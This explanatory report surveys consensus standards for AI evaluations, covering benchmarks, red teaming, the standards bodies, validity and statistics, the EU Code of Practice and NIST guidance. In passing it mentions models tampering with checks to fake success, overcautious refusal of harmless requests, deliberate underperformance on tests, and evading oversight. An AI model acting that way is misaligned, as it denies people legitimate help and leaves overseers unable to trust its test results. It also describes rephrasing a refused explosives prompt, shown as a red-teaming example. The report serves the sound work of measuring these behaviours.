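# Consensus standards for evaluating the capabilities and safety of AI models

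## Evaluations, standards and the bodies that write them

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system that produces evidence for a stated claim about it. The claim might be that a model can find flaws in commercial software, or that a chatbot refuses to help people make poisons. The model is the trained program, and the system is the model plus whatever a developer has built around it, such as filters, tools and a user interface. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when people use it well. Safety evaluations assess the risk of harm, including dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards and how the model tends to behave. A chemistry test can therefore be a capability evaluation, a safety evaluation or both, depending on the claim.

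Companies use evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and governments have begun to write them into law, but agreement on how to do them has lagged behind. *Under the radar?* (2024), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, drew on interviews with 16 experts and a literature review. It found no agreed terminology or set of methods, and no shared view of what "evaluation" covers. Some people meant tests of the model alone, while others included studies of a deployed product's effects on its users. Standards committees, government institutes, industry groups and expert panels have since started to write down agreed terms and methods. People often call all of the resulting documents "standards", but they differ a good deal in status.

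### The main kinds of evaluation

In an automated benchmark, a program gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers without a person judging each one. A second language model often does the scoring, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

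In an agent task, the model receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps on its own. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler et al., 2026) describes EVMbench, in which agents have to find, fix and exploit bugs in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). Software checks whether they succeeded.

In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weak points, adapting as they go instead of following a fixed list of questions. If a model refuses to answer a question about making an explosive device, a tester might ask about homemade fireworks instead. The Frontier Model Forum uses that pair of prompts in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* to show how much wording can change a model's response. A red-teaming exercise usually produces a collection of successful attacks, and its size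 depends on who the attackers were and how long they had.

A human uplift study compares how well people perform tasks with a model and with what they would otherwise have, such as an internet search. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a randomised trial of this kind with 500 participants on ordinary workplace tasks. Tidler and colleagues report that access to a model improved work quality by 25% on average and productivity by 61%, with no significant gain on open-ended tasks such as planning. A safety version would replace the workplace tasks with one such as planning a dangerous biological experiment.

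Propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can. To test it, an evaluator might set a programming task that has no honest solution and count how often the model tampers with the checks to appear to succeed. More of a capability makes success more likely, but a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. An overcautious model, for example, refuses harmless requests. Anyone setting a pass mark for a propensity may therefore have to put it somewhere in the middle of the scale.

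Formal agreement has started with the first of these kinds. In July 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They placed the other four kinds outside its scope but noted that many of the practices also apply to agent tasks.

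### Who relies on the results

Most of the people who act on evaluation results did not run the evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces the results through developers, buyers, regulators, funders and the media. Developers adjust their training in response to benchmark scores, and several of the largest have tied release decisions to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Investors fund models that score well. Buyers use scores as a proxy for qualities they cannot check themselves.

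Like buyers, regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they rely on leaderboards, technical reports, audits and incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them under standardised protocols. US agencies have similar needs but no similar law. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help those agencies judge the chemistry risks that models pose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

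Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that evaluations sometimes made no meaningful difference to what a company did or released. Buyers and regulators who do want to act on a score usually cannot repeat the test and have to rely on someone else's account of it, and a standard reduces how much of that account they have to take on trust.

### What makes a document a consensus standard

ISO/IEC Guide 2 is the shared standardisation vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body has approved after consensus. It defines consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interested group. The process must also try to take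 everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Consensus need not be unanimous. An objector who gets an answer and does not pursue the matter has not sustained their opposition, and a complaint about the layout of an annex does not concern a substantial issue. But if most of the testing laboratories opposed a central clause through to the final vote, the committee would lack consensus even with a majority in favour. A recognised body must also approve the text. Even if a hundred experts agree on it, it becomes a standard in this sense only when a body with the standing to do so adopts it.

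A legislature or agency makes a regulation, and people must obey it whether or not they agreed to it. Standards are voluntary by default, although a law or a customer's contract can require them.

Best-practice guides are advice, and an organization can issue one without anyone else's consent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, based its brief on interviews and workshops with safety experts from its member firms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consults more widely. In the notice *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it invited public comment on a draft guide to uplift studies from 24 November 2026 until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Anyone may comment on such a draft, but NIST decides the final text and an outside objector cannot block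 it.

A company can rewrite or abandon its own safety framework without anyone else's agreement. This is true of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both introduced in 2023, which specify the safeguards required for given capabilities.

Popular benchmarks have authority because many developers habitually report scores on them, but they are not standards. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of safety benchmark developers' views on how benchmarks are used and maintained, found no established norms for when to revise or retire one. In early 2026, as Tidler and colleagues recount, OpenAI reported that many items in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, had flaws and that it was increasingly likely that models had been trained on its contents. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark. No committee made that decision, and other developers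 were free to ignore it.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

European law gives an unusual legal effect to harmonised standards, which are consensus standards that a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to turn a law's general requirements into technical specifications. According to the Commission, the procedure for the AI Act begins when it sends a request listing the legal requirements the standards should cover. The standards organisations then draft the text, while Commission officials observe the meetings but take no part in the drafting. After publication, the Commission reviews the substance and, if it finds that the standard reflects the law accurately, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

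That citation creates the presumption of conformity. For example, the AI Act classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk, so a company that sells it has to show that its accuracy testing satisfies the Act. If a cited standard covers that testing, the company can show that it followed the standard, and an authority that still thinks the software breaks the law has to prove it. The company may use another method, but it then has to build its own argument that its testing satisfies the Act, as it would if no standard had been cited.

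The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These standards are for high-risk systems such as the hiring software, and do not yet cover general-purpose models. The Act also allows harmonised standards for those models, and lets their developers rely on a code of practice until such a standard exists. The code is voluntary and the Commission has endorsed it, but following it does not create the presumption of conformity.

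An existing international standard does not automatically qualify under the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The European Commission judged that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard instead.

### The five things a standard can fix

A standard for evaluations can specify the terminology, the contents of a report, the procedure, the test and the pass mark. The further down this list a standard goes, the less it leaves to the evaluator's judgement.

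Fixing terms matters because two laboratories can test the same model honestly and report very different figures, both called a "success rate". Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of completing any given hacking task on a single attempt, and that its attempts are independent. One laboratory allows one attempt per task and reports a success rate of about 20%. A second laboratory allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, so the second laboratory reports about 89%.

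Terminology still differs between documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise. It acknowledges that others call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". Its members use "capability elicitation" for adjustments that bring out what a model can do, while NIST's draft guidance calls this "performance optimisation".

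The table carries the hacking example through all five steps, with invented rules.

| What the standard fixes | A possible rule | What the evaluator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | "Success rate" means the share of tasks solved on the first attempt | How to design and run the test, and what to disclose |
| Reports | State the number of attempts, the prompts and the tools | How many attempts, which prompts, which tools |
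| Procedures | Allow ten attempts per task, and have a person read a sample of failed runs | Which tasks to set |
| The test itself | Use these 100 tasks and this scoring program | What score is acceptable |
| Pass mark | With its safeguards on, the system must solve no more than 5 of the 100 | Very little |

The committee that writes the standard exercises the judgement that the evaluator gives up. It picks the 100 tasks and the limit of 5 once, for everyone, so a bad choice affects every model tested under the standard.

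### The bodies

Eight bodies do most of the work described in the following sections. Only two of them, SC 42 and JTC 21, are consensus bodies in the strict sense of ISO/IEC Guide 2, regardless of what the others call their output.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence, develops international standards but cannot make anyone use them. Its members are national standards bodies, which each have one vote and send experts to draft the texts.

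CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European counterpart of SC 42. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set it up in 2021, and experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. JTC 21 drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act, so its work can gain legal effect in the EU, which an SC 42 standard does not have on its own. It can also adopt an international standard in full where the text fits the law.

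NIST is the US government's measurement agency, part of the Commerce Department. It publishes voluntary guidance on AI and prepares material for standards committees to take up, such as its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*. NIST invited comments on this outline, including on how it fits with existing ISO/IEC guidance. Outside organisations contribute through the NIST AI Consortium, called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026. One of its six task groups works on the zero draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

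NIST's specialist centre for advanced models began as the US AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary directed it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Developers work with it voluntarily.

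The centre's position was unsettled in late 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it had no permanent director and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Congress had also begun to ask why the centre no longer published its reports on the safety of particular systems.

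The centre did, however, keep publishing guidance. The uplift draft came out in November. In October, the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). A bill to establish the centre in law cleared the House Science Committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

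The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK coordinates it in 2026. Members compare methods and publish joint advice but cannot impose it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the members' "consensus areas", which reflect agreement among governments only. Companies and civil society groups have attended the Network's meetings without being members.

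MLCommons is a non-profit engineering consortium that builds open benchmarks, including MLPerf for computing performance and AILuminate for safety. People can join its working groups without going through a national standards body. MLCommons also contributes to SC 42. Two ISO/IEC standards on AI testing cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods, without requiring anyone to run them.

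The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The founding companies took charge of its charter, governance and funding (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*). The Forum documents its members' practices, such as their use of outside assessors (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), but has no authority over other developers.

The AI Evaluator Forum represents third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not develop. Some of them are paid by the developers whose models they test, which creates a conflict of interest. The Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent work. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside. The conditions apply only where evaluators and developers accept them.

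AI Evaluation Consensus, or Evals-consensus, is a research initiative whose participants come from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice and can nominate themselves. Tidler and colleagues describe its plan as a pre-registered protocol based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, usually over several rounds. The organisers typically declare consensus when agreement passes a percentage they chose beforehand. A standards committee has to deal with sustained objections from any important interest, whatever percentage agrees, so a statement that passes a Delphi panel could still fail in SC 42.

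## What makes an evaluation adequate

An evaluation is adequate if the evidence it produces is good enough for a stated decision. No test is adequate for every purpose, because decisions differ in what people need to know and how much error they can tolerate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) observes, for example, that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations that adopt AI use them to judge whether it can do a particular job.

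Suppose a bank wants a model to help its programmers find security flaws in the bank's software. It gives two models the same 200 pieces of flawed code, with default settings and one attempt at each. Model A finds 15% of the flaws and model B finds 40%, so the bank buys B. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, the test code resembles the bank's own, and the bank can switch supplier if the choice turns out badly.

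Model A's developer then cites the 15% as proof that A is too weak to help criminals and can be sold without safeguards against hacking. The bank's test is not adequate for that decision. A criminal can retry hundreds of times, connect the model to hacking tools, and profit from a single flaw in one valuable target, and the test measured none of this. A mistake would also harm people who had no say in the release.

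Two proposed reporting formats try to make an evaluation's purpose explicit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to name the decision a result informs and the outcome that would trigger each action, such as blocking a release. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) separates evaluations for choosing between models, which need clear comparisons on tasks like the buyer's own, from evaluations for deployment, which should err on the side of caution. An average score may be enough for the buyer, but *From More to Better* (2026) notes that rare and damaging failures can justify stopping a launch even when average quality has improved.

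### Four properties of a good test

Guidance on evaluations repeatedly emphasizes construct validity, external validity, reproducibility and sound elicitation. A test that lacks just one of these can still mislead.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability, tendency or risk that it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI stopped recommending in early 2026, shows how a test can lose validity. Its tasks came from real software projects, anyone could rerun them, and developers had a strong incentive to get the best performance from their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At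 least 59.4% of those problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. The top score was 80.9%, so broken problems may have accounted for most of the unsolved ones. Models had probably also trained on the benchmark's contents, so a higher score near the top of the scale could reflect memory instead of better programming.

Benchmark papers often give weak evidence of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Validity also depends on what people take the scores to show. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to be a generally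 valid test of school maths, but wanted a clearer explanation before anyone read its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. HonestCyberEval, a hacking test, shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw and lets it try repeatedly to exploit the flaw. This is a good measure of whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone has pointed out. Other evaluators can rerun the test cheaply, and the repeated attempts give the model a fair chance. But real attackers have to find the flaw themselves. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats failure on this test as informative and success as only a weak sign of risk.

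A result is reproducible if others who follow the reported method get the same result. Suppose a skilled team spends a month attacking a replica of a power company's network, using a model and the tools that real attackers use, and gets in. The exercise measures the right ability under realistic conditions, and the team has drawn out what the model can do. But if the team kept no logs and did not record the model's version, nobody can confirm the result or tell whether the next version is more dangerous. Even good records do not guarantee that a result can be reproduced. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that answers vary between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

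Poor elicitation, such as a badly chosen prompt or too few attempts, can hide a model's abilities. Bean and colleagues describe experiments in which a model rarely produced its highest-scoring answers, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any given attempt. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would probably have reported that the model could not do them, and others who repeated the test would probably have agreed. Conversely, if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will overstate how well the model would do on new ones.

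Not all theorists separate these properties. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that all validity evidence is ultimately evidence about the construct, as *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) recounts. Separating the properties, however, makes it easier to see what a particular test lacks.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

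A valid test still contains only some of the questions that an evaluator could have asked. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 5.5 points, so the plausible range is 74.5% to 85.5%. If a second model scores 84%, the 4-point gap is smaller than the margin on the difference between the two scores, which is about 7.5 points. A buyer who sees only the scores therefore cannot tell which model is better.

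A buyer who has the results for each question may be able to tell whether a model that scored 84% is better than one that scored 80% on the same test. Suppose the models got different results on only 12 questions, and the higher-scoring model was right on ten of them. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If they had differed on 40 questions and the higher-scoring model had been right on 24, the scores would be the same, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

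The 5.5-point margin applies to how the model would do on other questions of the same sort, not to how well it does on these 200. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. AI 800-3 deals with statistics, while NIST AI 800-2 covers how to run and report a benchmark.

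Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and scores 80% on a 200-question benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy has no margin of error, because it will score 80% every time it takes the test. Its generalised accuracy still has a margin of error of 5.5 points, because another 200 questions might be easier or harder.

Most models are less consistent than that. Their results vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Call the variance between questions B and the variance within a question W. For n questions and k runs of each, the 95% margins are:

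- benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(W / (n × k))
- generalised accuracy: 1.96 × √((B + W/k) / n)

For a score of 80%, B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If B is 0.12 and W is 0.04, the margins on the 200-question test are as follows.

| | One run of each question | Ten runs of each question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.8 points | ±0.9 points |
| Generalised accuracy | ±5.5 points | ±4.9 points |

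Ten runs reduce the margin on benchmark accuracy by two-thirds but hardly change the margin on generalised accuracy, because repeating a question provides no information about questions outside the benchmark. Many evaluators use a simpler formula, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n, which for a single run gives 5.5 points for either quantity. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this formula is valid for generalised accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

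AI 800-3 also proposes using generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The calculations above treat each AI model separately, while a mixed model analyses everyone's answers together. In a simple version, if p is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = the AI model's ability − the question's difficulty

If average question difficulty is set at zero, an AI model with an 80% chance of correctly answering an average question has an ability of 1.39. On a question one unit harder, ability minus difficulty falls to 0.39, and the chance of a correct answer falls to about 60%. The method is called "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's ability as a fixed number but treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve.

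If many AI models have answered the same questions, their combined results show which questions are hard. The method uses this information to estimate generalised accuracy with a smaller margin of error. NIST acknowledges that the method needs more assumptions than simple averages, but notes that it also gives evaluators some ways to check them. The simple version assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that a question that is hard for one AI model is equally hard for the rest. If those assumptions are wrong, the margin of error may be too small.

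Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The accuracy estimates were close to ordinary averages, and in many cases the margins were smaller. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A leaderboard could rank those pairs correctly on the published questions, but readers would not have good grounds to expect the same order on new ones.

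The analysis also found patterns that the averages hid. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. When judging whether logical arguments are valid, they were more likely to change their answer to the same question from one run to the next. A buyer who needs dependable answers might prefer the first pattern, because it is easier to learn which questions to avoid.

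*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used the same kind of statistical model in a smaller comparison of language models answering yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Four of the language models did not differ significantly from the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This does not prove they were equally good, since a larger test might have found a difference.

Generalised accuracy depends on what counts as a similar question. The statistics assume that the questions resemble a random sample from some wider class, but only 17% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling. AIME, a maths exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score supports a claim about other problems with convenient numbers, but not about the messier ones engineers face. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025)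 makes a similar point about ImageNet, a test of sorting images into categories. Researchers need further assumptions, and separate evidence for them, to treat a better ImageNet score as progress in image classification generally.

### What the EU Code of Practice demands

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns many of these ideas into commitments for the developers who sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires a full risk assessment at least before a developer places a model on the EU market. Appendix 3, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires the evaluations in this assessment to have "high scientific and technical rigour". This consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

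The Code's glossary, which Zacherl (2025) includes in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition, explains these terms:

- **Internal validity** means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws in method. Developers can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs and steps to keep test questions out of training data.
- **External validity** means that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers can show it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.
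- **Reproducibility** means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Developers can show it by giving the EU's AI Office their evaluation code and data, or by having a third party repeat the work.

The requirements on elicitation are more concrete. Developers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the kinds of tools it is likely to have when deployed. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Under these rules, the developer of model A could not rely on the bank's test, which used default settings and single attempts.

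The appendix also covers the people and resources behind the test. Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown, for example, by a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing power, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Where a decision depends on safeguards, developers must test those safeguards under attack. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

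Appendix 3 does not set a minimum number of questions, name a benchmark or specify a score. It also does not mention construct validity by name, although the Code separately requires methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". Developers define their own levels of risk and decide, with a safety margin, which are acceptable. They also run lighter checks, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life, and these do not have to meet Appendix 3. A quick check may be adequate for deciding whether to investigate further, even if it would not justify a release.

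### Can a standard specify adequacy?

The Code describes good testing but leaves developers to judge whether the results justify a release. A more ambitious standard could try to define an adequate evaluation outright. The argument that this is possible has three premises:

1. The properties of a good test can be stated in general terms.
2. Auditors can check for those properties without settling what the result means.
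3. A test that has those properties is good enough for the stated decision.

The main objection to stating the properties in general terms is that people can agree on the words but disagree about what they mean. Everyone may want a valid test of "harmlessness", but a parent, a security official and a free-speech campaigner would probably each have a different test in mind. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on work by Wallach and colleagues, who argue that nobody can properly validate a test until someone has turned such a loose idea into a definite concept. A standard that only requires a valid test doesn't settle what "harmlessness" means.

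But the standard can leave the dispute open and require each evaluator to define the construct, state what it leaves out and justify the choice of tasks. Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes all three steps, and the International Network has adopted much the same advice. General terms can also lead to specific practices. For example, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists ways to promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, from test design to documentation. The first premise therefore holds, provided that evaluators who define "harmlessness" differently do not present their scores as comparable.

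The second premise conflicts with a common view of validity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that in modern educational measurement, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. GSM8K scores, for example, may be good evidence about school maths but poor evidence about reasoning in general. An auditor can check reproducibility by rerunning a test, but to assess validity they must know what the developer claims the scores show.

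A defender of the premise can reply that the auditor needs to know the intended meaning but need not endorse it. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a four-step procedure from psychological and educational testing. The evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gives evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. An auditor can check that work without deciding how dangerous the model is.

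The check depends on what information is available about the evaluation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that benchmark documents often don't state explicitly what construct is being measured and provide little evidence about individual questions. A standard could require developers to disclose more, at least to auditors. Disagreement among experts is harder to remove. Two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers separately assessed each of 46 papers using the same detailed form, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two auditors applying the same clause to the same evaluation could easily reach different verdicts, so the second premise holds only in part.

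The third premise is the weakest, because a test can have every property in the standard and still provide too little information for the decision. Suppose evaluators make 200 realistic, well-designed attempts to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot, and none succeeds. With 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A small firm that wants the chatbot for its 50 employees might find that acceptable, but with that same result, a company that expects a million such attempts a year would have to accept that as many as 15,000 could succeed.

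A set of good tests can also miss the most important risk. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 public benchmark questions to capabilities and tendencies relevant to the EU AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliability. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A developer whose model scored well on all of these benchmarks could still know very little about whether people could lose control of it.

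It is best for a standard to state the decision an evaluation will inform and to keep that decision narrow. For example, a standard could plausibly specify what counts as adequate for deciding whether a model needs further testing. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test such as HonestCyberEval. If a model clearly fails even when shown the flawed code, it is unlikely to succeed against real software, and the evaluator may be able to stop there. If it passes or the result is unclear, the regulator can require BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities and costs more to run.

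Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable for a release, and Mougan and colleagues conclude that this takes a value judgement as well as scientific evidence. The first two premises are weak largely because definitions and evidence are missing, and a standard can require developers to supply them. The tolerable error depends on things outside the test: how a capability could lead to harm (the subject of risk models), what other evidence is available, and how to weigh the harm against the benefits of release. Two regulators could agree on everything about the chatbot test, including the 1.5% figure, and still disagree about whether to allow the release.

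## Standards for running and reporting an evaluation

To interpret a score, regulators need to know how the evaluator produced it. An evaluator who runs an existing benchmark has to choose the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the maximum answer length, the tools, the grader and the company whose servers run the model. Any of these choices can change the score. Standards bodies and government institutes have therefore started to write procedures for running evaluations, and researchers have proposed formats for reporting them. They specify a few of the choices and ask evaluators to disclose the rest.

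### How much the method changes the score

Different organisations often publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* collected 101,843 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of those groups (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Only 7.2% of the about 900 combinations of model and benchmark with results from more than one organisation showed a gap that large, probably because most had no metric in common.

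Some of the gaps are due to chance. On the 200-question benchmark from the previous section, where a model scores 80% and sometimes changes its answers between runs, two runs with identical settings would differ by more than five points only about 1% of the time. On a 30-question test, that would happen about a third of the time. *Evaluation Cards* applies the same 5% threshold to benchmarks of every length, so the 52% figure somewhat overstates the effect of method. But chance could explain gaps in half of the groups only if most of the tests were very short.

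Experiments on agents show where such gaps can come from. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how Princeton University researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. An agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently got different results. Agents often coped well with real faults, such as a tool that timed out, but failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

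Grading errors can also distort results. The Princeton team found errors in the grading of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that was rightly confident in its answer looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures, although the agents had not changed.

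In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn that a model may fail dramatically if the evaluator leaves out the input template the model learned during training, and that formatting details as small as spacing can shift scores a lot. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it does not quantify these effects.

### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

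In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on running benchmarks on language models and agents. The draft covers three stages of an evaluation: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the January draft in July.

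In the first stage, evaluators write down what they want to learn and then choose a benchmark that can measure it. The bank that wanted a model to find flaws in its software, for example, would record that it was choosing between two suppliers and cared about typical performance. According to the Princeton comment, the draft notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case instead of the average. The draft classes this as an emerging practice. NIST asked commenters which of the other practices were emerging and which were established.

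The draft gives four principles for running an evaluation: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (getting the best out of the model). These can conflict. For comparability, the bank would give both models the same prompt, but to get the best out of them it would write a separate prompt for each. Connecting the models to the bank's own tools would improve external validity but might be too expensive. Under the draft, evaluators decide how to balance the principles and should document their settings. The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which an evaluator makes a minor change, such as rewording the prompt, to see whether the result holds. Later practices in this stage cover tracking results and debugging.

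In the final stage, evaluators work out the uncertainty in the results, share the details and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. The draft covers the two sources of random variation that NIST AI 800-3 treats in more depth, and warns that the statistics may not account for other factors, such as the format of the prompt. A report could therefore give a correctly calculated margin of error of three points for a score that would change by ten points with a different prompt. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as the average, and lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

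The NIST draft fixes very few settings. Evaluators can allow different numbers of attempts and still follow it if they explain and report their choice, so readers can at least see why the scores are not comparable. Civil rights and civil society groups also responded to the draft, in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

### What the International Network adds

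The members of the International Network have published two documents. The first, a list of "consensus areas" that UK AISI posted in February 2026, mostly gives general advice to set clear objectives, make results repeatable and state the uncertainty. More specifically, it says evaluators should report each evaluation separately, with the elicitation they used, and make the headline findings clear to non-specialists. It also says they should consider testing in several languages, because safeguards that work in one may not work in another.

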